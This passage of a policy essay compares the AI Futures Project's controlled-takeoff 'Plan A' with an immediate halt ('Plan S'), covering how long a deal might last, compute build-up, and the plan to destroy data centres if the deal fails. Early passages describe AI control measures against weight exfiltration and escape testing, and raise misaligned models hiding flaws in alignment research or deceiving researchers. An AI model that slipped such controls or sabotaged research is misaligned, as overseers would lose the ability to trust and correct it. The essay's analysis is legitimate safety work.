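Eli Lifland, another member of the project, says that AI in the scenario reaches top-expert level about five years into the deal. Development pauses at that level while the AI systems work on alignment. The governments let companies continue to superintelligence only when they have very high confidence in alignment, which takes another five years.

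Most of the rise in capability comes from adding chips. Inspectors can see a data centre, whereas better algorithms could leak to a secret project. More chips also let developers accept what the project calls a safety tax, the loss of efficiency from using a safer method. Suppose a model that reasons in readable English needs ten times the compute of an equally capable one that reasons in neuralese. With a hundred times as many chips, developers would have ample compute to run the readable model. A company that chose it during a race would fall behind.

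The expert-level systems don't have to be fully aligned. Astral Codex Ten explains that safety depends mainly on control, meaning measures that keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Researchers build deliberately misaligned models under heavy guard to test whether they could escape.

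Control is much better at preventing an escape than at preventing bad research. A model that can't leave its data centre can still propose an alignment method with a hidden flaw, and people may approve it. To address this, the project would first use the models to make themselves more trustworthy, then give them harder alignment work once they can do it honestly. But people would still have to judge when the models can do that.

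The project also proposes making deals with misaligned AI systems as a further defence. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, asks why anyone should expect the AI systems of 2035 to honour these deals. In the scenario, reliable lie detectors for AI don't arrive until 2037.

Plan S, short for "Shut It All Down", would halt capability growth at once. In the version Lifland and colleagues prefer, the halt lasts at least three to five years. Governments then let AI capabilities advance towards top-expert level and eventually superintelligence, but much more slowly than in Plan A. This version is considerably milder than MIRI's draft agreement, whose restrictions might last for decades.

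Lifland thinks Plan S would be much better than the other options the project describes, including an unrestrained race and something like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In an online discussion, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better" than Plan A.

In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one member of the project makes a similar comparison, estimating the chance of a great future at 95% under a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50% under a crude ten-year slowdown and 20% with no slowdown. The crude slowdown imposes harsh compute limits with no exceptions for safety research, because the regulator can't tell safety research from other work.

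These figures are weaker evidence about timing than they seem, because they compare an excellent late stop with a clumsy slowdown and leave out a well-run Plan S. Both slowdowns also last ten years, so the estimates largely exclude the chance that the deal ends early, which is Lifland's main reason for preferring Plan A.

### How long would a deal last?

Lifland estimates a roughly 35% to 40% chance that an international deal will decline within five years, and stresses that this is very uncertain. "Decline" means the deal either dissolves or becomes much less effective, and Lifland thinks the two are about equally likely.

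If the risk were the same every year, and p were the chance of decline within five years, the chance of decline within t years would be

1 − (1 − p)^(t/5).

For three years, this gives 1 − 0.65^0.6 ≈ 23% at the lower estimate and 1 − 0.60^0.6 ≈ 26% at the higher one. For ten years, it gives 1 − 0.65² ≈ 58% and 1 − 0.60² = 64%.

| Years into the deal | Chance that it has declined | Plan A by then | Plan S by then |
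|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23–26% | Models improving again after a short pause | No increase in capability |
| 5 | 35–40% | About top-expert level | Still halted, or rising slowly |
| 10 | 58–64% | Superintelligence, if confidence in alignment is high enough | Probably still below or near top-expert level |

The AI Futures Project's published ten-year figure is lower, at roughly 48% according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Combined with Lifland's five-year estimate, it implies that a deal surviving its first five years has only a 13% to 20% chance of declining in the next five. The yearly risk would fall from 8–10% in the first five years to about 3–4% in the next five.

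One reason to expect some such fall is that better AI could, in Lifland's view, help people develop technologies that stabilise the deal. In the scenario, for example, reliable lie detectors for humans make cheating harder, because an official who refuses a test needs an excuse. But if the risk falls this way, most of it comes in the early years, before these technologies exist.

The fragility of deals counts against a long halt, but it also counts against Plan A, because the most valuable part of the plan, in which expert-level systems work on alignment, doesn't start until about year five. On Lifland's figures, there is a 35% to 40% chance that the deal will have declined by then. If the yearly risk is constant, the world would get, on average, only about two and a half of the planned five years of expert-level help under a working deal.

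Past agreements offer some support for both short and long estimates of how long an AI deal would last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. An AI deal would restrict something much more profitable than missiles, which is a reason to lean towards the shorter estimates.

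Friedman argues that inspectors can tell whether a country is complying with the deal but can't give it a reason to stay. Plan A would make American research available to China and give Chinese companies time to catch up. These concessions might persuade China to join, but a later American president might well see them as a reason to leave. Friedman prefers to start with narrower obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Friedman says the project's members individually put the chance that Plan A happens at between 3% and 15%.

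Lifland guesses, without much confidence, that a deal would be more likely to deteriorate under Plan S. Some of the critics expect the opposite, because everyone can recognise a halt at today's level, and once governments have agreed to go past that line, they may find it hard to agree on another.

### If the deal ends in its third year

If the deal collapsed after three years, Lifland thinks Plan A would by then have produced a lot of useful alignment research and better tools for making decisions. Plan S would have gained the same three years, but with much less useful work from AI.

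The size of this advantage depends on how much the models improve. Suppose that existing AI makes alignment research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, roughly METR's estimate for AI progress at Anthropic. Three years of Plan S would then be worth

3 × 1.7 = 5.1 years

of unaided research. Under Plan A, the first year would be the same because of the pause. If better models then gave a fourfold speed-up for two years, Plan A would be worth

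1.7 + 2 × 4 = 9.7 years.

The fourfold figure is only an illustration. It would nearly double the amount of research, which is far less than the gain expected later under the plan. *AI 2027* guesses that its readable model would speed up research 20-fold, and at that rate five years would produce as much research as 100 years without AI.

The capabilities companies would have when each plan ends also matter. After three years of Plan S, companies would restart with roughly the capabilities they started with. They would need time to build dangerous systems, and governments could use that time to revive the deal. Under Plan A, companies would already have better models and be closer to automating AI research, so the extra alignment work would have to be good enough to make up for the shorter time left.

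It might be, especially if that work included reliable ways to catch a model lying. The project also argues that studying more advanced systems makes the research more relevant. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the example of a long halt before the invention of the transformer, during which researchers might have produced a lot of safety work that didn't apply to later systems. But current models are much closer to the systems people worry about than pre-transformer models were, so research done during a halt that starts now seems less likely to be wasted in this way.

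### Compute that piles up during the deal

Under Plan A, companies would also have far more chips when the deal collapsed. Tom Davidson makes this objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which compares the new data centres to dry wood stacked in a city with a fire at its gates.

In the scenario, the world's AI computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of g, the speed-up is

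5^(log₁₀ g).

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and about 14 hours in 2040 (625 times faster). Nobody has tested the fivefold rule over anything like this range, so the 2040 figure deserves little confidence. But even two weeks would leave governments almost no time to react.

Better algorithms would also accumulate under Plan A, which requires companies to publish their methods and has governments decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could immediately use all the forbidden methods. Fear that a rival might do this could also tempt a government to leave first.

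Davidson notes that the harm from this depends on how bad things would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster one could hardly make matters worse. If the risk were 10%, perhaps because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, a collapse under Plan A could be much more dangerous than having no deal.

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem when it published the plan. It proposes that each country build its new data centres where the other can easily attack them. America would build in Mongolia, near China, and China would build in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Both would return to protected stores of chips of about the size they had before the deal. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

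Davidson doubts that the deal would work. An intelligence explosion might be over before anyone detected it, or the country that started it might copy the weights elsewhere before losing its data centres. Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to destroy the data centres. If the United States broke the deal and China responded by destroying American data centres, China would lose its own as well, and the United States might still be ahead. China might therefore prefer to race with all its chips intact.

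The economic damage would also be enormous, because both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then would make up much of the economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without human approval. That might make the threat more credible, but governments would surely hesitate to let AI systems bomb targets as protection against dangerous AI.

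*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that a deal without a way to destroy the chips could easily leave the world worse off than no deal. It still favours building the chips because inspectors can guard them but can't recall a published algorithm. Larsen considers the build-up worthwhile on three conditions: scaling quickly has large benefits, inspections are reliable, and compute can be reliably destroyed. Davidson's argument, if correct, removes the last condition.

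In the same essay, Davidson tentatively favours banning new chips and raising capability slowly through better software, rather than stopping development early. Software leaks more easily than chips, and with fewer chips developers might have to use methods that are harder to read. But governments that started this way could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

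Plan S could have a similar problem if chip factories kept running during the halt. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one commenter proposed an immediate halt in which governments would also destroy many existing chips, the factories, and the machines used to make advanced chips. The commenter thought rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another deal.

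A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world where nobody else had many. Another reply was that a slow restart wouldn't make up for all the useful AI work the halt had prevented. This variant largely addresses the fear that the race would resume at once, but governments would have to destroy an industry before seeing the disaster they are trying to prevent.

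### Is an immediate halt simpler?

AI safety writers also call this choice "Shut It Down" versus "Controlled Takeoff". Supporters of shutting down argue that their rule is easier to state and enforce. It amounts to training no new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. A controlled takeoff requires officials to keep deciding which new systems are safe enough, while companies press them to approve the next one.

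A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion imagined how this might go. An Indian company publishes a paper on training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, though the usual tests don't show it, and complain that the paper is too vague to show exactly what the company did. The American regulator has 200 staff and a backlog of unrelated complaints. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies seem to have copied something like the Indian method. Nothing terrible has happened, and no government wants a diplomatic crisis over one small step. The critic guessed that rules like these could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most.

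The story is invented but plausible. No single step looks worth a confrontation, so the capability ceiling can rise without anybody deciding to raise it. An official enforcing a complete halt on training would only have to establish whether the company had trained the Indian model, not how capable it had become.

The project's main answer is transparency. If companies publish their methods, outside auditors and rival companies can look for dangers that a small agency would miss. Companies also have less reason to invent better methods if competitors can copy them immediately. But Romeo Dean, a member of the project, reportedly conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would still have to come from regulation.

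Lifland accepts that the first phase of Plan S would be simpler and harder to get wrong, and that Plan A has a greater risk of catastrophe from raising capability too fast. But Lifland replies that anyone who wants to resume development eventually will need a system for judging safety anyway. This is a good reply to the version of Plan S with a halt of three to five years, which only postpones the difficult decisions. It is weaker against a halt of several decades, though Lifland thinks a deal is unlikely to last that long.

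The choice therefore depends largely on how well governments would run either plan. One critic thought Plan A made sense only if governance turned out surprisingly good. The 95% estimate in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* assumes good execution, and no comparable estimate exists for Plan A run by an agency like the one in the Indian story. A reader who expects regulators to be slow and distracted should probably lean more towards a simple halt than the project does.

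Simple rules can still be hard to adopt. The critic who preferred Plan S cited cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power as technologies that societies have held back. Cloning people would bring a country no obvious military advantage, so it is a weak precedent for AI. Nuclear power is a closer precedent, but restrictions on it varied widely between countries, and an AI halt that varied as much would let the most willing country go ahead.

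### What expert-level AI would add

Another critic of Plan A questioned whether its extra capability would help much. In that critic's experience, alignment research isn't limited by the things AI is good at or on course to become good at. The best work depends on unusual insight, which faster coding doesn't supply. The results from Anthropic's agents are consistent with this objection, because the agents did very well on a problem that people had chosen and a computer could score.

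The project expects a different kind of help. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says that solving enough of the science of alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, but that large numbers of fast and capable AI researchers might do it much sooner. If AI becomes as good as the best experts across fields, it should be able to choose research questions as well as write code. The critic's observation is about current AI and where it is heading, so it doesn't rule this out. But Plan A's first few years would depend on models closer to today's, and those are the years a deal is most likely to give researchers.

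Nate Soares of MIRI is more pessimistic. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says humans and AI systems working together on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. The right answer may be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts people would listen to it. The choice between the plans also depends on how likely human-level research models are to deceive the people who rely on them.

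The choice between an early and a late stop also depends on how fast human researchers can make progress on alignment alone. Some supporters of a long halt would use the time to make people more intelligent, for example through genetic engineering. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one of them wanted to raise the intelligence of whole populations. A member of the project replied that this would take at least about 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly, and that many people now racing to build superintelligence are already highly intelligent.

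Soares doesn't think attempting Plan A would necessarily be fatal. It might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance of working. But if they switched in year four, they would have to enforce the halt on better models and perhaps a hundred times as much computing power as at the start.
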